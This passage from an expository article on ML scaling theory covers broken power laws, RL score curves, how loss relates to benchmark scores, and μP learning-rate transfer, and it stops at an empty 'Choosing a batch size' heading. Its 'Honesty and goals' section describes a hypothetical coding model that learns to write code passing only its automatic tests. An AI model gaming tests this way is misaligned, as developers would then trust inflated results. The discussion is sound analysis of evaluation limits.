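Other breaks remain after subtracting a floor. In 2022, Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for "broken" power laws, which for a single break is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) × [1 + (x/m)^(1/f)]^(−c₁·f)

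Here a is the floor and m is the position of the break. For x far below m, the bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is c₀. For x far above m, the bracket behaves like (x/m)^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds three constants.

A formula like this can describe many curves that a single power law can't, but fitting it can't reveal a sharp break in advance. If c₁ = 0.1 and a run is at a tenth of the break point, a break with f = 1 already lowers the reducible loss by about 1%, which careful measurements might detect. A sharper break, with f = 0.1, changes the loss by less than one part in a hundred billion. A forecaster then couldn't infer the later slope, or even that a break exists, from any set of runs below the break.

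Theory can better predict a break in the loss curve if it connects the break to something measurable. In the linear model, the loss curve depends on the share of the target that lies in slow modes. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss from the unlearned part of the target follows a power law if and only if this share does, so a bend in the share implies a bend in the curve. Applying the rule to a language model would require measuring the share of its target in very slow modes, including modes that no run so far has had time to learn.

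### Reinforcement learning

After training a language model to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the update makes successful behaviour more likely. The quantity to predict is now a score instead of cross-entropy. The model also produces its own training examples, so the data change as it learns, which none of the laws above assume.

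A success rate can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep improving as a power of compute. In 2025, Khatri and colleagues instead fitted S-shaped curves of the form

score = R₀ + (A − R₀)/[1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

where R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness. Their experiments took more than 400,000 hours of processor time on graphics chips. They found that stable recipes followed predictable curves, and they successfully predicted the score of a run of 100,000 hours from its early part. Details such as how to average the loss over examples mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling, while some other differences between recipes changed the ceiling itself.

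The result extends the case for predictability to a very different kind of training, but it is a fitted law for the course of a run and doesn't explain why the curve has this shape. It also has the same weakness as a scaling law with an unknown floor. When C is far below C_mid, the gain is approximately

(A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B

With B = 1, two recipes can look almost the same in their first few dozen hours even though one will eventually gain 30 percentage points, with a midpoint of 1,000 hours, and the other 60 points, with a midpoint of 2,000 hours. A researcher can tell them apart only after the curves begin to bend. The fit also describes scores on one set of tasks, so a new set may need new constants.

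### Stating the limits before the failure

Defenders of these theories reply that every physical theory holds only under certain conditions. That answers the objection only when someone could have stated the conditions before the prediction failed, which was possible in some cases but not others.

The linear model does well here because theorists can calculate where its power law should end. Cagnetta and colleagues also expected their prediction for text to fail once the useful context approached the model's maximum context length. Theories of infinitely wide networks are an intermediate case. A 2023 study by Vyas and others, cited by Qiu and colleagues, showed that these theories describe the start of training well, but that real networks gradually drift from the predictions as the effects of finite size build up. Users of these theories know the direction of the error, but they also need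 an estimate of when it becomes too large.

The defence that a law is valid "for its regime" is weakest for Kaplan's law. Kaplan's group said that the loss must eventually flatten, but they did not warn that their advice on model size depended on the warm-up. Porian's group identified that condition four years later, after developers had trained large models following the advice. The defence is true in hindsight but would not have helped anyone in 2020.

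The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction between a regularity and a guarantee for fitted laws in general, and warns that scaling laws may break down at levels of compute or data beyond current experience. Researchers can't tell from a fit alone where it stops holding, but they can test for it. Lourie and colleagues found that their shortest training runs didn't follow the law, and dropped them because doing so improved the predictions for the middle-sized models. On its own, dropping those runs would only have explained away a failure, but they then tested the restricted law on the 268-million-parameter models, which had played no part in the decision. The collapse of loss curves offers a similar check on training settings.

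Mlodozeniec and Frei's method gives a range of forecasts instead of a single number. The range covers every set of constants that fits nearly as well as the best, but it assumes that the formula has the right form, so it doesn't allow for a break in the trend. Testing on a held-out size can also miss a break, because a developer planning a run larger than any before it can hold out only smaller runs, and the trend may break between the largest of those and the new run.

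## How much the loss says about what a model can do

A developer who can forecast a model's loss to within 0.01 nats still has to work out whether the model will pass a law exam. Critics say the loss is too coarse a measure to predict this. Researchers can check this by measuring both a model's loss and its scores on downstream tasks, which are tests of abilities such as answering exam questions or solving math problems. The results depend heavily on how researchers score the tests and what they hold fixed when comparing models.

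### Detail lost in scoring and averaging

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and the grader accepts it only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability q^10. The loss in this table is calculated for a model that gives probability q to every correct token.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Whole answers right |
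|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

When the accuracy q rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the loss falls by 0.47 nats and the score rises by only 11 percentage points. From 0.80 to 0.95, the loss falls by 0.17 nats and the score rises by 49 points. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model would usually score zero, so someone who saw only the scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly. Real errors are not independent. If they cluster in a few hard answers, the model gets more whole answers right than q^10 implies, but the score can still rise much more abruptly than the loss falls.

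Averaging the loss over all tokens also hides differences between kinds of token. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 on every kind of token, and another has a loss of 1.9 on 90% of tokens and 2.9 on the remaining 10%, which are the digits in calculations. Both have a mean loss of 2.0, but the first model gives the right digit about 2.5 times as much probability as the second does. For a five-digit answer, the factor is about 90. More lenient grading would remove the apparent jump in the table, but no grading method can recover a difference between digits and other tokens from the mean loss.

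### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) argued that the apparent jumps in ability came from the choice of score, as in the ten-token example, and not from a sudden change in the models. But a smooth loss doesn't rule out real jumps. In the skill model of Michaud and colleagues, individual skills appear abruptly while the total loss falls smoothly.

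In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps in test scores by plotting the scores against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and ran 12 tests on every copy.

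On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

To check whether the scoring had caused this, Du and colleagues rescored the two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and it also stayed at chance level until the loss reached about 2.2. Another was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. It did improve before the threshold, but this was misleading. A model that always gives four options 25% each has a Brier score of

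(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

without knowing anything about the subject. A model that starts out with confident wrong guesses can therefore get down to 0.75 just by spreading its bets evenly. The Brier score didn't go below 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

Du and colleagues therefore proposed a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss do not. If the amount of data is fixed and the size penalty is A/p^a, a threshold in loss also implies a threshold in the number of parameters p. If a is 0.34, a task that needs a 10% smaller size penalty needs a model about 36% larger.

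This is good evidence that scoring doesn't explain every jump. It also supports the critics on forecasting, because researchers found the value of 2.2 only by training models past it. Du's group trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and these stayed close to chance on all four tests. Someone with only those models could have predicted a larger model's loss from a scaling law, but would have had no trend in test scores to extrapolate.

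### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

A multiple-choice score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation from the loss to the score. It has three steps:

1. Convert the loss on the correct option into a probability, as a share of everything the model could have written next.
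2. Divide by the total probability of the options on offer, so that the options' probabilities add up to 1.
3. Mark the answer correct if the correct option has the highest probability.

Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, each has 0.2 and the model picks the correct one. If one wrong option has 0.5, the model picks that option instead. The loss on the correct option is 0.92 nats in both cases.

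A larger model can have a lower loss and a worse score on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 0.02 to the correct option and 0.01 to each wrong one, while a larger model assigns 0.05 to the correct option and 0.06 to a plausible wrong one. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct option, 3.0 nats compared with 3.9, but it gets the question wrong and the small model gets it right.

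Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each step matters, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For every question, they calculated how closely models' results correlated with their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the result was the logarithm of the correct option's probability. After the second step, which brings in the wrong options, it was above 0.75 for only about 40%. Marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlations further. Using the Brier score instead hardly helped, because the wrong options had already affected the result.

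Testing on more questions doesn't solve the problem, because changes in the probabilities of wrong options don't cancel out the way random errors do in an average. Moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct option. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options usually rise together with compute, so forecasters might be able to fit a separate trend for each option of each question. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether such trends would extrapolate.

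This also explains how a model can improve for a long time before its score does. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the Mamba architecture, which updates a running summary of the text instead of comparing tokens with one another as a transformer does. The model never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, but its loss on the correct answers followed a smooth curve. Du's continuous measures could have missed progress like this, because they compare the correct option with the wrong ones.

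### Forecasting scores from loss

Developers still want to forecast scores, and a common method has two stages. A scaling law predicts the loss from the compute, and a second formula converts the loss into a score. A typical choice for the second formula is a logistic curve,

score = floor + (ceiling − floor)/(1 + exp(k·(L − L₀)))

where L is the loss, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway up and k sets the steepness. Take a test with four options, so that the floor is 25%, and let the ceiling be 100% and k be 10 per nat. Near the midpoint, an error of 0.02 nats in the forecast loss changes the forecast score by almost 4 percentage points. A model whose loss is half a nat above the midpoint would score 25.5%, which is almost impossible to tell from guessing. A forecaster who had only such models couldn't estimate k or L₀.

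Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked whether scores on 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues rose along a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. They did for 18 tasks, or 39%. The paper sorts the other 28 into five groups: tasks where the score got worse as the models improved, changed direction, was very noisy, had no clear trend, or jumped in an S-shaped curve.

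The 39% is a share of tasks in one collection, and loss can still be informative about the other 61%. In the S-shaped cases, the score depends on the loss, but a forecaster can't tell where the rise will start. A task may also show no trend because it is too hard for the models tested or because the models are too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues, whose models covered a narrow range of losses, but it did show one in Gadre's study, which covered a wider range.

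Lourie and colleagues also found that small changes in set-up could change the result. Gadre's and Magnusson's studies shared ten tasks and some of the training text, but differed in details such as the wording of the questions, the model architecture and, for some tasks, the number of options. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the score rose and fell as the loss improved in Gadre's study but followed a clean trend in Magnusson's.

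The choice of text used to measure the loss can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on another collection called RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. When they measured the loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models did, though the models and their scores were the same. Switching from web pages to code shifts each model's point sideways on a graph of score against loss, by different amounts for models trained on different text. Anyone who says that a model does well "for its loss" therefore has to say which text the loss was measured on.

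### Models trained on the same text

The link between loss and ability is much stronger when researchers compare models trained on the same text. In Du's experiments, the scores of the 1.5-, 6- and 32-billion-parameter models lay on the same curve when plotted against loss. When their losses were equal, a small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one trained briefly. The 28 smaller models, each trained from scratch with its own learning-rate schedule, also largely followed a common curve. On the TriviaQA quiz, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, which is nearly perfect. On MMLU it was weaker, at −0.80, because many scores were still at chance level.

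Du and colleagues found the same pattern in published figures for LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, except that early in training the largest model did worse than smaller ones with the same loss. They suspected that smoothing in the published graphs had caused the difference, but couldn't check.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested which choices affect the link, using more than 6,000 saved copies of models. They changed the training text, architecture, tokenizer, model size, context length and optimiser settings. In each case, they checked whether the new models stayed on the same curve relating one loss to another. The curve has the form

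test loss = K·(training loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on a given text can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost no effect on the curve, and the tokenizer and architecture usually had little. Changing the training text moved it substantially.

They also compared models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training. The figures are losses on the correct answers, so lower is better.

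| Training text | Architecture | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.24 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 4.51 | 3.23 | 4.70 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 5.04 | 2.94 | 4.75 |
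| C4 | Llama | 5.33 | 2.95 | 4.78 |

Switching the training text from C4 to FineWeb-Edu cuts the loss on MMLU by about 3, while switching between Mamba and Llama, a transformer, changes it by at most 0.3. C4 gives the worst results on MMLU but the best on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, so no single loss figure could rank these models correctly on both tests.

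Architecture still has some effect. The Mamba and Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu had the same loss of 2.90 on that text, but their losses on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, were 5.27 and 5.73. Mayilvahanan's group also found that some models from another team did not fall on the expected curve, possibly because they used the same weights for reading tokens and for predicting them. The group cites a 2024 study by Saunshi and colleagues in which building a deep model gradually from the layers of a smaller one changed the relationship between loss and accuracy.

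In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues call the link between loss and capability the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is the exponential of the loss). They rely on it to choose between transformer designs by their loss. This is reasonable for their purpose, because they trained all the models on the same text and only needed to know which design was better. They restrict their method to research that improves the model while holding the data fixed, and expect research on improving the data to need other techniques.

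The correspondence between loss and ability holds only for models trained on the same text. Developers often improve a model by choosing better training text, and the correspondence can't show whether a lower loss after such a change means greater ability. It also can't rank models from different companies, which rarely train on the same text. A developer who knows that two models will have equal ability also still has to find out what that ability is. Mayilvahanan's results concern the loss on correct answers. They don't establish how that loss translates into test scores, and Schaeffer's group found most of the unpredictability in that step.

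### Equal loss and unequal transfer

Two models with the same loss on the same text can differ in how useful they are for further training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, showed this with artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss exactly. They generated the text from random grammars, a simple statistical process with hidden states, and an existing language model restricted to 2,000 common tokens. They then trained networks to fill in missing tokens until the loss was almost at its minimum.

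The researchers measured what the networks had learned by freezing each one and training a simple linear classifier on its internal representations. One classification task was to identify a hidden grammatical category. At nearly equal loss, larger networks did better than smaller ones by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of text. Networks also kept improving on such tasks when training continued after the loss stopped falling.

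Liu and colleagues also trained a network with a second objective, designed to make it less useful for other tasks without changing its loss. On one grammar task, this network scored 83.1% and a normal one 89.9%, although their losses were nearly the same (3.206 and 3.204). A hypothetical look-up table that gave the correct probabilities, and therefore had the lowest possible loss (3.196), scored only 71.2%. The correct probabilities are enough to fill in missing words, but they don't represent the grammar in a form that a simple classifier can use.

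The trace of the Hessian, another aggregate quantity, did track the difference. It is the sum of the loss surface's curvatures in all directions, whereas sharpness is only the largest of them. On a different grammar task, the normal network had a trace of 8.0 and scored 55.7%, while the damaged one had a trace of 19.3 and scored 50.2%. Liu and colleagues proved, under some assumptions, that the noise from small batches slowly moves a network towards flatter places among solutions with equal loss. This noise persists even at the minimum because the text remains partly unpredictable. Their result counts against using loss alone but suggests that a theory of aggregates could improve by adding a second quantity.

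It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary language models. Du and colleagues objected that Liu's theory applies only very near the lowest possible loss, and that large models are far from it. The normal network in Liu's test was 0.008 nats above its minimum, while Besiroglu's formula puts Chinchilla about 0.16 nats above the lowest possible loss. The experiments also measure different things, because Liu's group trained a classifier on top of each network, whereas Du's group gave the models questions without further training.

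### Predictions from individual tokens

If averaging hides useful detail, forecasters could use the losses on individual tokens instead. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict a language model's later test scores from its past scores and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of text. They trained the network on 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 collections of text.

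The predictor used the first 20% of each new run to forecast the scores for the rest. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws, even though Hu and colleagues gave the logistic laws the true later loss instead of a forecast. On Pythia models and a 7-billion-parameter model that wasn't a pure transformer, the logistic laws' errors were about four times as large as on familiar types of run, and the new predictor was again more accurate. In 76.6% of comparisons between two training set-ups, it correctly predicted which would finish ahead.

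The 44% doesn't measure the value of token losses alone, because the new predictor could also see how the run had scored so far and the logistic laws could not. Hu's group trained a version that saw only the past scores. Here are its errors on three tests, in percentage points:

| Predictor | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA (physical common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic law | 3.57 | 4.01 | 2.61 |
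| Past scores only | 2.11 | 0.92 | 1.38 |
| Past scores and average probability | 2.08 | 1.79 | 2.27 |
| Past scores and token probabilities | 2.02 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

MMLU's 57 subjects count as separate tasks, out of 66 in total, so MMLU dominates the overall average. Past scores account for almost all the improvement on MMLU. On HellaSwag and PIQA, adding the token probabilities cut the remaining error by nearly half, which is better evidence that averaging those probabilities loses useful information. Adding only the average probability made the forecasts worse on eight of the ten tests that Hu and colleagues list separately.

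The method is unsatisfying as a theory because its predictor has 19.5 million parameters of its own and doesn't explain why a score rises or which tokens matter, even when its forecasts are accurate. It also needs early scores from the run it is forecasting, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to start that run.

### What post-training changes

Most deployed models go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions, give preferred kinds of answer or solve particular kinds of problem. The pretraining loss describes the base model before this happens. Teams that start from the same base model, and therefore the same pretraining loss, can end up with models that score very differently. Du and colleagues note that instruction tuning can raise scores on MMLU and GSM8K, two of the tests on which they found a loss threshold.

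The base model's shape may also matter, although it hardly affects the loss. According to Liu and colleagues, Tay and others found that deep, narrow transformers did better on downstream tasks than shallow, wide ones with the same pretraining loss. Someone planning further training may therefore have to consider the model's shape.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated, without using the loss, what score developers can reach after post-training with a given amount of pretraining compute. Using about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly tested models, they fitted an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that 98% of models should fall on or below. The curve describes the best results people were getting, apart from a few outliers, rather than the average.

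Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 operations. At that scale, the curves give 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions; 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. These figures depend on the post-training methods in use when the models were made, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether curves fitted to models from one period still held for models from the next, using four periods up to March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, newer models kept scoring above the curve.

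The effect of post-training also varied between tests. Base models were already close to the curve for post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH and IFEval. One plausible reason is that MMLU-Pro mostly tests knowledge, which a model gets largely from pretraining, while the other two test problem-solving and following instructions, which a base model has had little practice in. If so, pretraining loss should be a better guide to knowledge than to problem-solving, though Zhang's data can't show this directly because they record compute instead of loss.

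Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less. The best scores after post-training rose with compute much more consistently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts a model's potential more reliably than it predicts the model's raw score before post-training. But their data come from models that people chose to build and publish, and a new training method could raise the whole curve, as has happened in mathematics.

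### Honesty and goals

The experiments on loss and ability mostly measure how well models answer test questions, so they provide little direct evidence about whether a model is honest or what it will try to do. The definition of the loss gives some reasons to expect that the loss is only weakly related to either.

A model lowers its loss by matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose 70% of web pages that discuss a question repeat a popular mistake and 30% give the right answer. An ideal predictor gives the mistake a probability of 0.7, and its average loss on the answer is 0.61 nats. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the mistake 0.1 would have a loss of 1.64 nats. On such questions, a lower loss means a less truthful answer. The loss also doesn't show whether the network has stored the right answer and could give it after different training.

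Two models with the same loss can also behave differently. The reducible loss is the average gap between a model's probabilities and the true ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Two models with zero reducible loss would give the same probabilities on ordinary text. But if the reducible loss is 0.16 nats, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that the probability of any given set of next tokens is off by at most 28 percentage points on average, so two models with that loss can be wrong in different places. Neither the loss nor this bound limits what models do on inputs unlike the training text, and Liu's damaged network shows that someone can deliberately change what a network is good for while hardly changing its loss.

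Post-training adds another gap between loss and ability, because it usually rewards results that a grader can check. Suppose two coding models start from the same base model, and so have the same pretraining loss, and pass the same share of automatic tests. One has learned to write working programs, and the other has learned to recognise the tests and write code that passes only those. A developer could tell them apart by trying tasks that the tests don't cover, or perhaps by using interpretability tools to find out what each network computes.

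## What the theories have changed in practice

Simon and colleagues concede that engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in their daily work. In *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC concluded from talking to deep learning engineers that academic theories of training had not been useful for language models, with the notable exception of a set of rules for adjusting a network's settings as it grows.

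### Why the best learning rate depends on width

A developer can't afford to train a very large network ten times to find its best learning rate. Under the usual conventions, the best rate changes with width, so settings tuned on a small network may not suit a large one.

Take a neuron that receives n signals of size about 1. As described earlier, the contributions through its random starting weights mostly cancel, so its total input has a size of about 1 at any width. Most language models train with Adam or a variant of it, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that every weight moves by about η per step. These movements are not random. They line up with the signals that produced them, so they add up instead of cancelling, and one step changes the neuron's input by about

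n × η

With a learning rate of η = 0.001, the change is about 0.26 at width 256 and 8.2 at width 8,192. The change at width 8,192 is much larger than the original input, so the wider network needs a lower learning rate.

Greg Yang's recipe, called maximal update parameterisation and usually written μP, builds this correction into the settings. For a hidden layer with n inputs, trained with Adam, the rule is

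variance of starting weights ∝ 1/n

learning rate = η₀ × n₀/n

where n₀ is the width of a small network and η₀ is the best rate found on it. One step now changes a neuron's input by about η₀ × n₀, whatever the width. A rate of 0.001 at width 256 becomes about 0.00003 at width 8,192.

μP keeps the first layer's learning rate fixed as the network gets wider, divides the rates of the hidden and output layers by the width, and starts the output weights smaller than usual. The first layer is treated differently because, in a language model, it looks up a list of numbers for each token, and Adam changes each number by about η per step at any width. Dividing its rate by 32 would leave the lists in the wider network almost untrained. These rules are the "rich" limit described earlier, worked out for each type of layer.

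### What tuning on small networks saved

Yang and his co-authors tested the method in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). In a small image classifier with the usual settings, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192, but under μP it stayed almost the same. They then tuned small networks and copied the settings to larger ones.

| Large model | Small model used for tuning | Cost of tuning | With copied settings | Comparison |
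|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 40 million parameters | 4 million | Same as tuning the large model directly | Median score 35.33 | 35.00, tuned directly |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | About one BERT-large training run | Loss 1.683 | 1.731, existing settings |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | 7% of the large model's training | Loss 1.98 | 2.03, original settings |

The translation test is the fairest because both methods had the same compute budget, enough for 64 trials on the small model or 5 on the large one. The team repeated the whole search 25 times. The best scores, which measure overlap with human translations, were nearly equal, at 35.53 with μP and 35.45 with direct tuning of the large model. The difference was larger among the weaker searches, where the 25th percentile was 35.27 with μP and 33.62 with direct tuning. Copying settings from the small model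 without μP made training diverge.

In the GPT-3 comparison, the team's rerun with the original settings mistakenly used a different method of encoding word positions from the μP model. It also used lower numerical precision, at which the μP model's training kept diverging. Tuning may therefore not explain the whole gain of 0.05 nats. Still, the μP model performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model with twice as many parameters, and tuning took 7% extra compute.

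Many language models with published recipes have since used variants of the method, according to *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025). The evidence for the largest commercial models is circumstantial. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used μP, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites a μP paper that OpenAI staff co-wrote.

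### Why copying settings works, and when it fails

The theory implies that the best settings approach fixed values as width goes to infinity, but not how quickly. The small network has to be wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled, yet narrow enough that its loss would still fall with more width, since otherwise there would be no reason to train the large network. *Tensor Programs V* calls the existence of such a width a theoretical puzzle. Simon and colleagues also say that the theory does not fully account for the method's success, because it describes the limit of infinite width, while the widths of real networks are far smaller than the sizes of their data sets.

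*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) gives an exact condition for when tuning the learning rate on a small network and reusing it on a large one beats tuning the large one directly, given a large enough compute budget. Suppose the gap between a width-n network's best loss and the infinite-width network's shrinks as n^(−α), and the gap between their best learning rates shrinks as n^(−β). Near the best rate, the loss is roughly quadratic in the learning rate, so using the small network's rate raises the large network's loss in proportion to the square of the gap in rates, or n^(−2β). Tuning the small network is the better choice if 2β is greater than α.

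Suppose α = 1, the learning rate is the only setting to tune, and a run takes n² operations. The remaining loss gap then falls as the compute budget to the power −0.4 with direct tuning, and to the power −0.5 with copied settings if β = 1. With ten times the compute, 40% of the gap remains with direct tuning and 32% with copied settings. If β = 1/2, copying also gives an exponent of −0.4, so it has no advantage over direct tuning.

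μP alone does not guarantee a large enough β. Ghosh and his co-authors built artificial problems on which copying settings was no better than direct tuning. In one experiment, the best learning rate shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, so a rate tuned on narrower networks was clearly wrong for wider ones. They conjecture that in ordinary networks a few directions in each layer produce most of the fall in loss, behave alike at every width, and determine the best rate, while extra width mainly improves the many minor directions. Their measurements on Llama-style transformers trained with Adam fit this picture. With Muon, the improvement was spread over many more directions.

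Kosson and colleagues found that the derivation's main assumption holds only briefly, which is a more basic problem. The rule assumes that weight changes line up with the incoming signals much better than the weights themselves do. But a training step averages over a whole batch, so the other examples interfere with each example's effect. If the examples are independent, the interference is larger than an example's own effect by a factor of about the square root of the ratio of batch size to width. With a batch of 1,048,576 tokens and a width of 6,144, that factor is about 13. In their language-model runs, the weight changes soon stopped being better aligned than the weights, which removed the reason for giving wide networks smaller relative updates.

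They found that the method still works because of weight decay, a separate setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This shrinkage eventually balances the growth from training. From then on, the size of an update relative to the weights depends only on the learning rate multiplied by the decay coefficient. In the version that works well, developers raise the decay coefficient by the same factor by which μP lowers the learning rate. The product therefore stays constant, and μP's correction fades, leaving only the effect of smaller updates early in training for wide networks. The group got most of the same benefit without μP by adding a warm-up in which the learning rate rises exponentially, although μP handled high learning rates slightly better. A long linear warm-up did not work as well.

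The derivation also covers only width. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports that a learning rate tuned on a small image model transferred well to wider models of similar depth, but not to a much deeper one. Theorists have proposed handling depth by scaling each layer's correction by 1/depth or by 1/√depth, the two infinite-depth limits described earlier. In the experiments of *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026), which combined Muon with AdamW, the best learning rate stayed roughly fixed under a 1/depth rule but moved under a 1/√depth rule. Longer training needs another adjustment, and *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) pairs μP with a cube-root rule for the number of steps.

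### Whether trial and error could have found the rule

LawrenceC argued in *Quick Paper Review* that engineers could have found such rules by experiment or from a simple model. A network with one hidden layer, no nonlinear functions and a single number x as its input is enough to show the idea. Its output is

(v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) × x

Under the usual settings, the u's start with a size of about 1 and the v's with a size of about 1/√n. One step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds θu to each v and θv to each u, where θ depends on the error. The new output then contains the term

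θ × (u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²) × x ≈ θ × n × x

which grows with width. Under μP, the v's start with a size of 1/n and have a learning rate of 1/n, while the u's have a learning rate of n. The same term becomes θ × (1/n) × n × x = θx. The matching term from the v's is θ × n × (n × 1/n²) × x, which is also θx. Both layers now contribute equally at any width.

This calculation comes from *Tensor Programs V* itself, so LawrenceC is right that much of the result doesn't need the heavy mathematics. But a linear network solved on paper is also a theory, and it is one of the simplified models that Simon and colleagues count as evidence for learning mechanics. So LawrenceC's argument counts against the elaborate versions of the theory more than against theory in general.

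The claim that experiment would have been enough has better support. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared μP with a fitted law. They trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters at several learning rates, with one rate for all layers, and found that

best learning rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the model lowers the best rate by 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by 22%.

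They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, setting the learning rate by the fitted law in some runs and by μP in others. The models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The fitted law gave better test scores at both sizes. After a final stage of training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the fitted rate and 42.2% with the μP rate. On a similar exam in Chinese, it scored 42.8% and 40.6%, respectively.

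Zhou's group also tuned the rates of different parts of the network separately, and this hardly changed the loss. They attribute this to a newer feature that normalises the vectors compared in the attention layers. When they left the normalisation out of their measurements, the attention scores grew with width, as Yang's paper had described. A change in architecture had therefore fixed part of the problem μP was designed to solve. The comparison covered one type of architecture and one learning-rate schedule. It also combined μP with newer rules for weight decay and training length, so the width rule may not have caused the lower scores.

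Theory has helped with choosing a large model's settings. Yang's 2022 paper described the usual practice of guessing them from a small model as hit-or-miss, and theory supplied a rule that reduced the tuning needed. The theory's explanation was incomplete, though, and by 2026 a fitted formula could do better in at least one realistic case.

### Choosing a batch size

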